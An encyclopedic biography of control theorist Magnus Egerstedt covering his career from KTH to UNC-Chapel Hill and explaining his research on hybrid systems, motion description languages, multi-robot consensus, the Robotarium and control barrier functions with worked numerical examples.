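# Magnus Egerstedt: his career and research from KTH to Georgia Tech, UC Irvine and Chapel Hill

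## Education, appointments and honours

Magnus Egerstedt (born 1971 in Täby, outside Stockholm) is a Swedish-American control theorist and roboticist. On 2 March 2026 he became provost of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, a post that also carries the title of executive vice chancellor. He earned his doctorate at the Royal Institute of Technology (KTH) in Stockholm, spent a year and a half at Harvard, taught at Georgia Tech in Atlanta for twenty years and then ran the engineering school at the University of California, Irvine. Most of his research is about teams of robots. In an interview for UCI Samueli School of Engineering's *Meet Magnus* (2021), he described the basic problem as writing rules for individual robots so that useful patterns emerge in the team, even though no robot has complete knowledge of the world.

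### Control theory and feedback

Control theory is the mathematics of steering a system, such as a robot, towards desired behaviour. For example, a wheeled robot might have to drive 10 metres down a corridor and stop. In open-loop control, it follows a plan made beforehand, such as running the motors at 1 metre per second for 10 seconds, without measuring its progress. This works as long as the planner's assumptions hold. If the battery is low and the wheels turn at only 90 per cent of the commanded speed, the robot stops at 9 metres and nothing in the plan corrects the error.

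Feedback, or closed-loop control, means choosing each action based on sensor measurements. Suppose the robot measures the distance x it has covered and keeps setting its speed to one tenth of the distance left, v = 0.1(10 − x). It starts at 1 metre per second and slows down as it nears the mark. With healthy motors the remaining distance shrinks as 10e^(−0.1t), where t is the time in seconds; with the weak motors it shrinks as 10e^(−0.09t). Both go to zero, the second more slowly, but even with weak motors the robot is within 5 centimetres of its goal after a minute, and the controller needs no information about the battery.

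A robot controlled by feedback will park a metre short if its sensor reads a metre too much, and it can overshoot and swing back and forth if its feedback rule reacts too strongly to slightly old measurements. Much of control theory therefore consists of proofs that a feedback rule settles down (stability) and still does so when the model of the machine is somewhat wrong (robustness). A short biography in KTH's *Activity Report 1998/1999* listed these two topics as Egerstedt's main interests when he was a doctoral student.

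### Education and doctoral thesis

Egerstedt's October 2020 curriculum vitae lists a bachelor's degree in philosophy and linguistics from Stockholm University, dated March 1996, and a master's in engineering physics from KTH, dated September 1996. Other biographies describe the same bachelor's degree as philosophy or theoretical philosophy. In an interview with the UCI Samueli School of Engineering, he said that he had in some sense always been an engineer but had realised this "in a rather roundabout way", and that the detours had led him to support flexible degree programmes.

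In August 1996 he became a research assistant in KTH's Division of Optimization and Systems Theory. The division is part of the mathematics department, which is why Egerstedt, a roboticist, has a doctorate in applied mathematics. He also worked in the Centre for Autonomous Systems, a consortium of KTH groups in computer vision, mechatronics, signal processing and control that studied machines capable of advanced tasks in unpredictable surroundings. *Doctoral theses* (Forsgren, 2001) lists his advisers as Xiaoming Hu, a specialist in nonlinear control, and Anders Lindquist, who held the division's chair and headed the mathematics department.

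Egerstedt defended his thesis on 14 April 2000. *Motion planning and control of mobile robots* (Egerstedt, 2000), the abstract that accompanied the notice of the defence, covers planning smooth paths, using error feedback to keep a robot on a path, and switching between robot behaviours.

The planning method starts from a list of waypoints, each with a time attached, and a linear model of the machine (one in which doubling the command doubles the response). It looks for a curve that passes close to the waypoints without demanding violent commands. Write u(t) for the command, y(t) for the position and αᵢ for the waypoint at time tᵢ. The standard way to express the compromise is to minimise

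∫ u(t)² dt + Σᵢ wᵢ (y(tᵢ) − αᵢ)²

The integral is the energy used, the sum penalises missed waypoints, and the weights wᵢ set how much each miss matters. For example, a robot on a straight line, whose command is its speed, should be 1 metre away after 1 second. The best plan is a constant speed c, which gives a total of c² + w(1 − c)². This total is lowest at c = w/(1 + w), so the robot covers 50 centimetres when w = 1 and 90 centimetres when w = 9. It reaches the waypoint exactly only in the limit of infinite weight.

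Passing close to the waypoints makes sense when they are imprecise, because a curve forced through every noisy measurement would jerk from one to the next. The gentler curves are called smoothing splines, and Egerstedt developed this version with Clyde Martin and Shan Sun of Texas Tech University. KTH's project description lists air traffic control and the interpolation of noisy data as uses. In the abstract, Egerstedt also infers that a robot could probably redraw its path while moving if something unexpected happened, because the curves take little computation. The abstract does not report a trial of this use.

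A simple way to make a robot follow a path is to move an imaginary point along it on a fixed schedule and have the robot chase the point. If the point moves at 1 metre per second and a person blocks the robot for 5 seconds, the point gets 5 metres ahead, perhaps round a corner, and a robot that heads straight for it will cut the corner. In the thesis, the point's motion depends on how far away the robot is. Suppose the point moves at 1 metre per second when the robot is right beside it, and its speed halves with each metre of separation. On a straight path, if the robot is stuck, the point is about 2.2 metres ahead after 5 seconds and 5.4 metres ahead after a minute, compared with 60 metres after a minute on the fixed schedule. Egerstedt, Hu and their colleague A. Stotsky had presented a method of this kind for a car-like robot at a conference in Florida in December 1998, under the name "virtual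 vehicle approach". According to the thesis abstract, the method does not depend on a detailed model of the robot, and the feedback makes it robust to disturbances and measurement errors.

The last part of his thesis dealt with combining several controllers in one robot without endlessly switching back and forth between them, and it led into his early research on hybrid systems.

### Appointments

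The table is based on his curriculum vitae up to 2020 and on the universities' notices after that. ECE stands for Georgia Tech's School of Electrical and Computer Engineering, and IRIM for its Institute for Robotics and Intelligent Machines.

| Dates | Post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| August 1996 – December 1999 | Research assistant and doctoral student | KTH, Stockholm |
| 1998 | Visiting scholar | University of California, Berkeley |
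| January 2000 – July 2001 | Postdoctoral scholar, with Roger Brockett | Harvard University |
| August 2001 – June 2006 | Assistant professor | Georgia Tech, ECE |
| July 2006 – June 2010 | Associate professor | Georgia Tech, ECE |
| July 2010 – July 2021 | Professor (Schlumberger Professor 2013–2016, Julian T. Hightower Chair 2016–2018) | Georgia Tech, ECE |
| January 2014 – August 2016 | Associate chair for research and external affairs | Georgia Tech, ECE |
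| August 2016 – July 2018 | Executive director | Georgia Tech, IRIM |
| August 2018 – July 2021 | Steve W. Chaddick School Chair | Georgia Tech, ECE |
| 19 July 2021 – end of February 2026 | Stacey Nicholas Dean of Engineering | University of California, Irvine |
| Since 2 March 2026 | Executive vice chancellor and provost | University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill |

A school chair at Georgia Tech, like a department head elsewhere, runs the staff, degree programmes and budget of one discipline. A dean runs a whole school or college, usually with several departments. The provost is a university's chief academic officer. In *Provost column*, Egerstedt (2026) wrote, "In my experience, most people have no idea what a provost is," and explained that the office oversees everything in the academic mission, from students and faculty to classes and research.

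Brockett, Egerstedt's host at Harvard, was a senior figure in control theory. He had joined the Harvard faculty in 1969 after teaching for six years at MIT, where, according to the American Automatic Control Council's *Roger W. Brockett*, he developed the textbook *Finite Dimensional Linear Systems*. While at Georgia Tech, Egerstedt also held shorter visiting professorships, the longest back at KTH from May to December 2007.

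Published accounts disagree about several of these dates. An early speaker biography, the University of Maryland's *Magnus Egerstedt*, places the Berkeley visit in 1998. KTH's report for July 1998 to June 1999 records a seven-month stay, which must have run into 1999 if all seven months fell within the reporting year. He returned for September 1999, so "1998" is best read as the year of the main visit.

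Egerstedt began his postdoctoral post at Harvard in January 2000, more than three months before he defended his thesis in Stockholm in April. KTH's activity report for 1999/2000 also lists him as a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard "since January 2000".

Egerstedt moved to Irvine in 2021, not 2020. In October 2020 he was still signing as school chair in Atlanta. Georgia Tech announced his appointment on 1 April 2021 in *School Chair Magnus Egerstedt Named Dean of Engineering School*, with effect from 19 July. On 26 February 2026, Brandt (2026) already called him the provost at Chapel Hill in *Jabbari to Serve as Interim Dean*, but his first day there was 2 March, according to UNC-Chapel Hill's *Magnus Egerstedt talks about his priorities* (2026). Faryar Jabbari, a control theorist on the Irvine faculty, took over as interim dean on 1 March.

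A larger discrepancy concerns his last post in Atlanta. In November 2025, UNC-Chapel Hill wrote in *Magnus Egerstedt named executive vice chancellor and provost* that he went to Irvine from the Julian T. Hightower Chair and had co-founded IRIM. His curriculum vitae shows that he gave up the Hightower title in July 2018 and became Chaddick School Chair the next month, and Georgia Tech confirms that he still held that post when he left. Both he and Georgia Tech list him as IRIM's executive director, and neither mentions a founding role, so "executive director" is the safer description.

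### Fellowships and the academy

Three distinctions recur in Egerstedt's official biographies. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the international engineers' association, made him a Senior Member in 2005 and a Fellow, its highest grade of membership, in 2012. Colleagues nominate candidates for Fellow for their accomplishments in engineering or research, and the IEEE admits at most one in a thousand of its voting members each year. The International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), which links national control organisations worldwide, made him a Fellow in 2020. He had earlier been vice chair of its technical committee on discrete event and hybrid systems.

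Egerstedt was elected to the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences in 2019. The academy draws its members from business and public life as well as research, so membership recognises broader standing in engineering than a specialist society's fellowship does. Lindquist, his former adviser, had been a member since at least the 1990s. Egerstedt is a foreign member, which the Irvine and Chapel Hill biographies omit. By the time of his election, he had worked in the United States for almost twenty years. KTH named him its alumnus of the year in 2013.

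### Offices in the Control Systems Society

The Control Systems Society (CSS), the part of the IEEE devoted to control, publishes several of the field's main journals and organises the annual Conference on Decision and Control. Egerstedt was an associate editor on its conference editorial board from 2002 to 2005 and editor of its electronic publications from 2009 to 2012. Members elected him to the board of governors for 2014 to 2017. He was vice president for financial activities in 2017 and 2018, then vice president for member activities from 2019. His curriculum vitae, written while he was still serving, gives no end date for that last term, but the roster published by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2022) dates his successor, Marika Di Benedetto, from 2021. He was also due to chair the society's main conference in Austin in December 2021, five months into the Irvine deanship.

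The same roster lists him as president-elect for 2022, when he led the committee on long-range planning. He was president in 2023 and 2024. There was no president-elect in 2023, and he led both the planning committee and the executive committee that year (IEEE Control Systems Society, 2023). He also represented the society as a director of the American Automatic Control Council, the umbrella body for control organisations in the United States. Carolyn Beck became president-elect in 2024 and took over long-range planning (IEEE Control Systems Society, 2024). Egerstedt was dean at Irvine throughout his presidency.

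## Early research on hybrid systems, 1998 to 2003

Hybrid systems, such as the robots in the last part of Egerstedt's thesis, move continuously while their controllers switch abruptly between rules. At Harvard, he and Brockett then studied the minimum number of bits needed to instruct a robot.

### Hybrid automata and Zeno executions

A hybrid automaton is a model with a finite set of modes, each with its own continuous motion, and rules for jumping between them. A simple robot needs two modes. In "go to goal" it drives straight towards its destination, and in "avoid obstacle" it drives directly away from any obstacle its sonar detects. It jumps to the second mode when an obstacle comes within a safety distance, say half a metre, and jumps back once the obstacle is farther away. In *Behavior Based Robotics Using Regularized Hybrid Automata*, Egerstedt, Johansson and colleagues (1999) wrote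 such a model as a collection (Q, X, I, f, E), where Q is the set of modes, X the continuous variables such as position, I the permitted starting states, f the law of motion in each mode, and E the jumps.

Some of these models have the defect of allowing Zeno executions, in which a hybrid automaton makes infinitely many mode changes in a finite time. They are named after Zeno of Elea, the Greek philosopher whose Achilles chases a tortoise through an endless series of ever shorter stages. The usual example is a bouncing ball, which has only one mode, free flight. Each bounce counts as a mode change that reverses the velocity and returns the ball to the same mode.

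Suppose a ball falls from 10 metres and loses half its speed at every bounce. The first fall lasts t₁ = √(2 × 10/9.81) ≈ 1.428 seconds. The ball leaves the ground at half the speed with which it landed, so it takes t₁/2 to go up and another t₁/2 to come down. Every later flight lasts half as long as the one before. The total is

t₁ + t₁(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = t₁ + 2t₁ = 3t₁ ≈ 4.28 seconds

In the model, the tenth bounce comes about 6 milliseconds before the 4.28-second mark, and infinitely many more occur in the time that remains. The run never gets past 4.28 seconds, and a simulator that computes one bounce after another never reaches that time. A real ball deforms and comes to rest after finitely many bounces.

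This can mislead an engineer who uses the model to check a design. In *Zeno Hybrid Automata*, a lecture for a Berkeley course, Johansson gave the example of two leaking water tanks that share one hose. The hose delivers 4 units of water per second, the tanks lose 2 and 3, and the controller moves the hose to whichever tank has fallen to its minimum level of 1. Together the tanks lose 1 unit per second more than they receive. If each starts with 2 units, both are down to the minimum after 2 seconds, and by then the controller has moved the hose infinitely often. Real tanks would keep draining, but no run of the model reaches 2 seconds, so a search through its runs would never find a tank below the minimum.

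Regularization means changing a hybrid automaton, for example by adding a mode, so that its runs can continue past the Zeno time. For the ball, Egerstedt and colleagues replaced the rigid ground with a stiff spring. As the spring gets stiffer, the motion approaches that of a ball that bounces until the Zeno time and then stays on the ground.

### Sliding past an obstacle

The two-mode robot can also produce a Zeno execution, but it does all its switching at a single instant, whereas the ball's flights get shorter and shorter. This happens at the edge of the safety zone when the goal is on the far side of the obstacle. "Go to goal" pushes the robot into the zone and "avoid obstacle" pushes it straight back out, so in the idealised model it changes mode infinitely often in no time. A physical robot needs time to sense and turn, so it overshoots the edge in both directions and zigzags, which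 engineers call chattering.

One way to avoid this is to run both controllers at once and blend their commands. Egerstedt and his co-authors, Karl Henrik Johansson, John Lygeros and Shankar Sastry of the University of California, Berkeley, accepted that blending gives smoother motion. But with blending, an engineer can no longer tell from the mode which rule the robot is following. The researchers wanted to keep that correspondence because it makes safety and performance easier to analyse. Egerstedt had been a visiting scholar at Berkeley.

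They kept the hard switches and added a third mode, in which the robot slides along the edge of the safety zone. The idea comes from A. F. Filippov's theory of differential equations whose right-hand side jumps. Write f_OA for the velocity that obstacle avoidance asks for and f_GA for the one that goal attraction asks for. The sliding velocity is

f_s = a f_OA + (1 − a) f_GA

with a between 0 and 1, chosen so that f_s is perpendicular to f_OA. Since f_OA points straight away from the obstacle, a perpendicular direction runs along the edge of the zone.

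Put the obstacle due east of the robot and the goal beyond it, 30 degrees north of east. Then f_OA = (−1, 0) and f_GA = (0.866, 0.5). For f_s to be perpendicular to f_OA its east-west part must vanish:

−a + 0.866(1 − a) = 0, so a = 0.866/1.866 ≈ 0.464

This gives f_s ≈ (0, 0.268), due north. The number a can be read as the share of time spent retreating. A robot that switched infinitely fast would retreat for 46.4 per cent of the time and advance for the rest, and its east-west movements would cancel. As the robot rounds the obstacle, the direction of the goal turns away from the obstacle, a falls to zero and "go to goal" can take over again. If the goal lies exactly behind the obstacle, f_GA = (1, 0), a = 1/2 and f_s = 0, so the formula gives the robot no direction to slide in.

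The team tried the method on a Nomad 200, a research robot with 16 ultrasonic sensors, but published results from the robot's simulator so that all the runs could start from identical conditions. With blended behaviours, the simulated robot curved smoothly round the obstacle. With hard switches it chattered, and with the added mode it got past in a way the team judged satisfactory, although only one behaviour was active at a time. The published results are plotted paths, without travel times, path lengths or counts of mode changes. Egerstedt and colleagues stated that the same code also ran on the real Nomad "in a satisfactory way", but they gave no data from those runs.

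Software can generate the new mode automatically because the mode needs only the two velocities that the controllers already supply. The team expected the method to extend to more than two behaviours, but the published test had two. Egerstedt later used control barrier functions to guarantee robots' behaviour. These functions limit a robot's commands so that it stays within a set of safe states.

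### How feedback shortens instructions

Feedback is usually valued because it corrects errors, such as those caused by a robot's weak battery. While Egerstedt was at Harvard, he and Brockett argued that even when nothing goes wrong, a robot that can look around may need shorter instructions. They proved the main theorem in *Feedback Can Reduce the Specification Complexity of Motor Programs* (2001) and added an analysis of driving directions in a longer paper with the same title (2003). The term "motor program", which comes from the study of how the brain controls muscles, here means a string of instructions that specifies a movement.

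They measured a string s, with instructions from an alphabet S, by its description length:

L(s, S) = |s| × log₂ card(S)

Specification complexity is the number of bits in the shortest instruction string that makes a system carry out a given task. A string s takes |s| log₂ card(S) bits, where |s| is the number of instructions in the string and card(S) is the number of instructions in the alphabet S. For example, ten instructions, each chosen from left, right and straight on, take 10 × log₂ 3 ≈ 16 bits.

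Their model is a machine with finitely many states, such as a car that is always at one of a finite set of junctions. Each instruction has three parts: an open-loop command, a feedback rule that turns observations into commands, and an interrupt that determines when the machine reads the next instruction. The machine applies the same instruction until the interrupt fires, so a single instruction can take it through many states. But the alphabet of instructions has to contain every feedback rule that one might want to send, and there are a great many of them.

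Feedback saves the most bits when a rule ignores nearly everything the driver could see. Suppose a driver can turn left, turn right or go straight, and a rule specifies which to do at each street sign. A rule that covers 1,000 signs is one of 3^1000 possible rules, so it takes 1,000 × log₂ 3 ≈ 1,585 bits to specify. On the route from Harvard to Brown University that Egerstedt and Brockett analysed, only 14 signs mattered. Treating all the others as a single observation, "other", leaves a rule with 15 entries, which takes about 24 bits. These figures exclude the interrupt, which adds one bit per entry in both cases.

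Theorem 4.1 makes this general. Call the goal x_f and let X_f be a region around it where feedback works. The theorem requires that:

- the machine has at least two open-loop commands;
- X_f is observable, meaning that under some feedback rule the machine can work out its state from finitely many observations without leaving X_f;
- X_f has fewer distinct observations than states, and none of them also occurs outside X_f;
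- repeating one open-loop command brings the machine into X_f from any state outside it;
- the machine can reach x_f from every state in X_f without leaving X_f.

Under these conditions there is a feedback machine for which

(specification complexity with feedback) / (specification complexity in open loop) ≤ 4 card(X_f) / radius

The radius is found by counting, for each state, the commands needed to reach it from the worst starting point, and taking the smallest count. With feedback, a single instruction is enough to reach the goal: the machine repeats the open-loop command until its observations show that it has entered X_f, then follows the feedback rule. Egerstedt and Brockett showed that this instruction takes at most 4 card(X_f) × log₂ card(V) bits, where V is the set of open-loop commands. An open-loop string for the worst starting point has at least as many commands as the radius,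 and each command takes log₂ card(V) bits. Dividing one length by the other gives the bound.

For example, a corridor might have 1,000 positions, two commands (step left and step right) and recognisable markings along the last 10 positions, where the goal is. The radius is 500, because even the middle of the corridor is 500 steps from the farther end. The bound is 4 × 10/500 = 0.08, so the instruction with feedback is at most 8 per cent as long as the open-loop string. If the feedback rule had to cover all 1,000 positions, the same formula would give 8, which would not guarantee any saving.

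Egerstedt and Brockett summarised the theorem as a reduction that depends on the size of the whole state space relative to the region where feedback works. But the bound contains the radius, which can be much smaller than the number of states. A square grid of 100 by 100 junctions has 10,000 states but a radius of only 100, so the bound is useless if the region has 25 or more states.

The way the comparison counts bits also favours feedback. It counts every step of an open-loop string separately, even when the command stays the same, although "step right 999 times" would fit into a dozen bits or so. It also counts only the bits in the instructions and leaves out the observer, the part of the machine that works out the current state from past observations, so some of the saving comes from knowledge already built into the robot.

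The model assumes perfect sensing. It does not account for missed street signs, false sonar echoes, wheel slip or travel time. Egerstedt and Brockett made their argument conditional on reliable sensory information, so it complements the older arguments for feedback, which start from uncertainty.

### Driving directions and landmarks

To see how people mix feedback with open-loop control, Egerstedt and Brockett took directions from MapQuest, an online route planner, for 20 trips from one Harvard building to other American universities, 724 instructions in total. They classified each instruction as feedback or open-loop by the share of its bits that came from reading signs. "Turn right onto Quincy Street" relies mostly on feedback, because the driver has to watch for the sign. They counted "Stay on I-93 (22.7 km)" as open-loop because the car has an odometer. They then compared the two classes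 by distance from the nearer end of the trip.

Instructions are more likely to be sign-based within 38.5 kilometres of the start or the destination, and open-loop farther away. This fits the idea of a long movement without feedback followed by careful steering near the goal. The result does not test the theorem, and the 38.5-kilometre figure depends on the sample, the normal curves that the pair fitted to it and their decision to treat measured distance as open-loop.

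Robots often navigate by a series of landmarks, each with its own small region where feedback works. In *Some Complexity Aspects of the Control of Mobile Robots*, Egerstedt (2002) extended the theorem to such chains. The regions' contributions to the bound add up, so in the corridor five landmarks with 2 positions each give the same bound as one region with 10. He concluded that robots should use many landmarks that are easy to detect.

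He also calculated the best sensor range for a robot searching a grid for its goal. A longer range means fewer sweeps, but each extra position the robot can distinguish lengthens its instructions by adding an entry to its feedback rule, so an intermediate range is best. If the robot first reduces its readings to the direction of the goal, the rule has the same number of entries at any range (seven on a flat grid), so a longer range is always better.

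### Linguistic control and MDLe

Egerstedt (2002) introduced a talk at the University of Maryland, *Linguistic control of mobile robots*, by contrasting the handful of instructions people use to give each other directions with the commands a classical controller specifies at every instant. He proposed a "linguistic control theory" to bridge this gap. He had used the term a year earlier in *Linguistic Control of Mobile Robots* (2001), a conference paper that also covered how robots can learn behaviours. In 2003, the US National Science Foundation supported this research with a CAREER award, its grant for early-career faculty.

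The theory builds on motion description languages, which Brockett began developing in the late 1980s. A program in such a language is a string of pairs (k₁, ξ₁), (k₂, ξ₂), …, where each k is a control law and each ξ an interrupt. The robot follows k₁ until ξ₁ changes from 0 to 1, then follows k₂, and so on. Delmotte, Egerstedt and Austin wrote obstacle avoidance in this form in *Data-Driven Generation of Low-Complexity Control Programs*. The robot heads for the goal, and each time it meets an obstacle, it runs the pair "avoid obstacle, go to goal". Their avoidance rule makes the robot follow the obstacle's outline clockwise instead of backing off.

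Manikonda, Krishnaprasad and Hendler introduced MDLe, the "extended" version, in *Languages, Behaviors, Hybrid Architectures, and Motion Control*. Its smallest unit is an atom, which consists of a control law, an interrupt and a time limit. Programmers combine atoms into behaviours and behaviours into plans, and each behaviour and plan has its own interrupt. For example, a plan to cross a room can have the interrupt "bumper touched", which stops everything in the plan.

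In *On The Structural Complexity of the Motion Description Language MDLe*, Hristu-Varsakelis, Egerstedt and Krishnaprasad gave MDLe a formal grammar and proved that the language is context-free but not regular. Its programs can nest to any depth, as brackets do in algebra, and a machine with finitely many states doesn't have enough memory to check that every bracket closes. Standard methods for writing compilers still apply, and a group at Maryland had built a compiler for MDLe.

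MDLe cannot express everything that a hybrid automaton can. An automaton can leave one mode for either of two others, depending on which event happens first, and Hristu-Varsakelis and colleagues showed that a simple branch of this kind has no equivalent in MDLe. Conversely, an automaton with one mode per control law cannot express a plan that uses the same control law twice with a different interrupt each time, because it does not record which step of the plan it has reached.

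They also published programs for a wheeled robot in a Maryland laboratory. A sequence of eight atoms moves the robot from the back of the room to the front. The robot drives until its sonars detect a given pattern of open and blocked directions, then turns, aligns itself with a wall and drives on. The robot-specific code is inside the control laws and interrupts, so the same plan can run on a somewhat different machine. They did not report how often the robot completed the route.

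In later work under the same award, Delmotte and colleagues took up the reverse problem of finding short programs that would reproduce recorded behaviour, using ten ants roaming in a tank as their example. They also refined specification complexity to give common modes shorter codes. In the string σ₁σ₂σ₁σ₃, half the instructions are σ₁, so each instruction takes 1.5 bits on average and the string takes 6 bits, compared with 6.3 if all three modes were equally likely. Directly finding the program with the fewest bits proved too hard, so they minimised either the length of the string or the number of distinct modes.

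*Symbolic Planning and Control of Robot Motion* (Belta, Bicchi and colleagues, 2007), a survey that Egerstedt co-wrote, still listed recovering programs from example trajectories among the largely unsolved problems, along with finding the smallest number of modes that guarantees a given robot completes its mission.

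## Research, teaching and administration at Georgia Tech, 2001 to 2021

Egerstedt's early theory dealt with single robots. In December 2001, four months after he started at Georgia Tech, he and his former adviser Xiaoming Hu published a paper on robots that move in formation, and over the next decade teams of robots became his main subject. In a multi-robot system, robots coordinate as a team, usually with each one using only local information, such as the positions of nearby robots. In a large team, this is often the only information a robot has, because sensors and radios have a limited range.

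### The averaging rule

Suppose a team has to gather in one place, but nobody has chosen the place. Each robot can sense a few others, its neighbours, and moves part of the way towards them. If xᵢ is the position of robot i, one step of the rule is

xᵢ(new) = xᵢ + ε Σⱼ (xⱼ − xᵢ)

where the sum runs over the robot's neighbours and ε is the step size. Control theorists call this a consensus or averaging rule.

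Put three robots on a line at 0, 3 and 9 metres. The middle robot senses both of the others, and they sense only the middle one. With ε = 0.25, the first step gives:

- first robot: 0 + 0.25 × (3 − 0) = 0.75
- middle robot: 3 + 0.25 × [(0 − 3) + (9 − 3)] = 3.75
- last robot: 9 + 0.25 × (3 − 9) = 7.5

The average position stays at 4 metres after the step, because two neighbours always pull each other equally hard in opposite directions. The distance between the outer robots shrinks by a quarter at every step, and after 20 steps it is less than 3 centimetres.

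A network is connected if a chain of neighbours links every robot to every other. The robots all converge on the average of their starting positions, even if no robot sees the whole team, provided the network stays connected, sensing works in both directions and the step size is small enough. Any step size below 1 divided by the largest number of neighbours works, which here means below 0.5. With a step size of 1, the three robots would jump to 3, 6 and 3, then 6, 0 and 6, then 0, 12 and 0, and the swings would keep growing.

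If the middle robot and the last one lose contact at the start, the first two robots meet at 1.5 metres and the last one stays at 9. The rule includes no way for either group to detect the split, since the members of each group already agree. Robots can cause such a split by moving out of range of each other. In 2007, Egerstedt and his doctoral student Meng Ji published a method for coordinating robots while keeping them connected.

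The same rule can produce formations if each robot applies it to its position minus an assigned offset. With offsets of −1, 0 and 1 metre, the three robots' adjusted positions start at 1, 3 and 8 and converge on 4, so the robots end up evenly spaced at 3, 4 and 5 metres.

An operator might also want to steer a whole team by driving just one robot. Suppose they drive the middle robot while the outer two follow the averaging rule. The outer robots have the same single neighbour, so the distance between them shrinks by a quarter per step wherever the middle robot goes, and the operator can never spread them out. Driving one of the end robots avoids this problem. In a 2009 paper, Egerstedt, Ji, A. Rahmani and Mehran Mesbahi of the University of Washington analysed how such limits depend on the shape of the network.

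Mesbahi and Egerstedt brought this kind of mathematics together in their book *Graph Theoretic Methods in Multiagent Networks* (2010). A graph is a set of points joined by lines, which here represent the robots and the links between them. Its Laplacian is a matrix with each robot's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for each link. For the three robots in a line, the eigenvalues of the Laplacian are 0, 1 and 3. The second smallest eigenvalue is positive exactly when the network is connected. In this example it also sets the speed, since the outer distance shrinks to 1 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.75 of its previous value at each step. Removing the link to the last robot disconnects the network, and the eigenvalues become 0, 0 and 2.

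### The Robotarium

The Robotarium is a Georgia Tech laboratory that lets outside users program its robots over the internet. In *Robotarium*, a recorded talk, Egerstedt (2020) said that only a handful of laboratories in the world could afford to run large robot teams, and that even those left their robots idle. When he measured his own, they were moving less than 5 per cent of the time. When the Robotarium opened, Georgia Tech (2017) quoted him complaining that robotics research was "largely a resource competition".

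*The Robotarium* (Pickem, Glotfelter and colleagues, 2016) described the prototype, a tabletop arena of 130 by 90 centimetres with up to 20 small two-wheeled robots. Each robot, called a GRITSBot, weighed up to 60 grams, cost about $60 to build and ran for up to 40 minutes before recharging itself wirelessly. In three endurance tests of 140 to 240 minutes, three robots charged 408 times in total and needed human help three times. The team had shortened each cycle to about 3 minutes of driving and 3 of charging, so the tests included many dockings but few full discharges. In a separate test, a robot's real path differed from the simulated one by 5 millimetres on average.

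The paper presents experiments by only three outside groups. A group at the University of Texas at Dallas had six robots form a hexagon. Researchers at the University of Illinois made five robots meet despite a sixth that worked against them. Plain averaging cannot do this, because a single robot that stays still eventually draws all the others to its position. A group at the Tokyo Institute of Technology got robots to face the same way. The paper won the award for best multi-robot paper at the 2017 International Conference on Robotics and Automation.

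The full laboratory opened on 22 August 2017. The National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research paid the $2.5 million cost. Maderer (2017), in *Robotarium*, described a room of 725 square feet (67 square metres) with a white arena of 12 by 14 feet, where up to 80 palm-sized robots could drive at once. Quadcopters were due to be added within weeks.

A user registers, downloads a simulator and writes a script in MATLAB, a programming language popular with engineers. The script sets the number of robots and the length of the experiment, then repeats a loop in which it reads the robots' positions, calculates a velocity for each and sends out the velocities. The averaging rule takes only a few lines, and Egerstedt used it as the sample program in his talk. After the user uploads the script, software checks it for errors and places it in a queue. When its turn comes, the laboratory's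 server runs it without live control from outside, transmitting the velocities over wifi while overhead cameras track the robots. The robots then drive back to their chargers, and the user receives the data and a video.

The script runs on one central computer, and the prototype's robots had no distance sensors, so the server calculated what each robot would have sensed. An experiment therefore tests a rule with real wheels and motors, which simulators often model poorly, but not with faulty onboard sensors, which are part of what makes local coordination hard.

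### Control barrier functions

Many users write rules for idealised points that cannot collide, and the programs from Dallas and Illinois had no collision avoidance of their own. Someone might also deliberately upload destructive code. The laboratory could not restrict users to a list of approved manoeuvres, because researchers need to try unusual ideas, including bad ones. It also had to run around the clock, and Pickem, Wang and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Safe, Remote-Access Swarm Robotics Research on the Robotarium* that this makes a collision almost certain eventually, even if the risk at any moment is small. If each experiment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash, the chance of at least one crash in 3,000 experiments is 95 per cent.

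Older collision-avoidance methods make robots repel each other more strongly as they get closer. According to Egerstedt, this did not suit the Robotarium, because its robots are densely packed and the repulsion would keep them too far apart. The team used control barrier functions instead. Georgia Tech's *New Lab to Give Nation's Researchers Remote Access to Robots* credited the collision-prevention algorithm to Aaron Ames, a colleague of Egerstedt's who had applied barrier functions to adaptive cruise control.

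A control barrier function h is a function that is non-negative on safe states. To keep a robot in those states, engineers limit its commands by the condition

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. Far from danger h is large, and the condition allows it to fall quickly. Near the edge of the safe region h may fall only slowly, and at the edge, where h = 0, it may not fall at all. A robot that starts in a safe state therefore stays in one.

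For example, a robot is x metres from a wall and must stay at least 0.1 metres away, so h = x − 0.1. If its command u is its velocity, then dh/dt = u. At x = 0.3, h is 0.2, and with γ = 1 the condition becomes u ≥ −0.2. If the user's program commands −0.5 metres per second, towards the wall, a filter replaces this with the nearest permitted value, −0.2. It would leave a command of −0.1, or any command to back away, unchanged. If the program keeps commanding −0.5, the robot slows down continuously. Its remaining margin is 7 centimetres after one second and 1 centimetre after three, and never reaches zero. With a larger γ, the filter changes fewer commands but the robot slows down later. With γ = 5, the robot could keep moving at 0.5 metres per second until it was 0.2 metres from the wall.

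For a pair of robots, h is the square of the distance between them minus the square of the minimum safe distance. The server looks for the commands closest to the user's that satisfy the condition for every pair and for the arena's walls. There are 45 pairs for 10 robots and 4,950 for 100. Pickem and colleagues measured 5.6 milliseconds per calculation for 10 robots and 78 for 100, and the latter is too slow for a system that updates 30 times a second. When each robot considered only its neighbours, the calculation took 5.4 milliseconds per robot in a team of 100.

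In one demonstration, 35 robots had to swap places by driving through the centre of the arena at the same time. With the filter on, they spiralled round each other, although nobody had programmed a spiral. The filter prevents collisions but does not ensure that the robots complete their task. Two robots ordered to swap places along a single line would stop face to face and stay there.

The proof assumes that a robot immediately moves at the velocity the filter allows. A two-wheeled robot cannot move sideways, so the software has to convert each velocity into wheel speeds. A heavy robot also needs room to brake. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016) extended the method to teams of agile and cumbersome robots with limited acceleration in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*. The proof also depends on accurate position measurements. If the camera placed the robot in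 the example 5 centimetres too far from the wall, the robot would creep to within 5 centimetres of the wall instead of 10.

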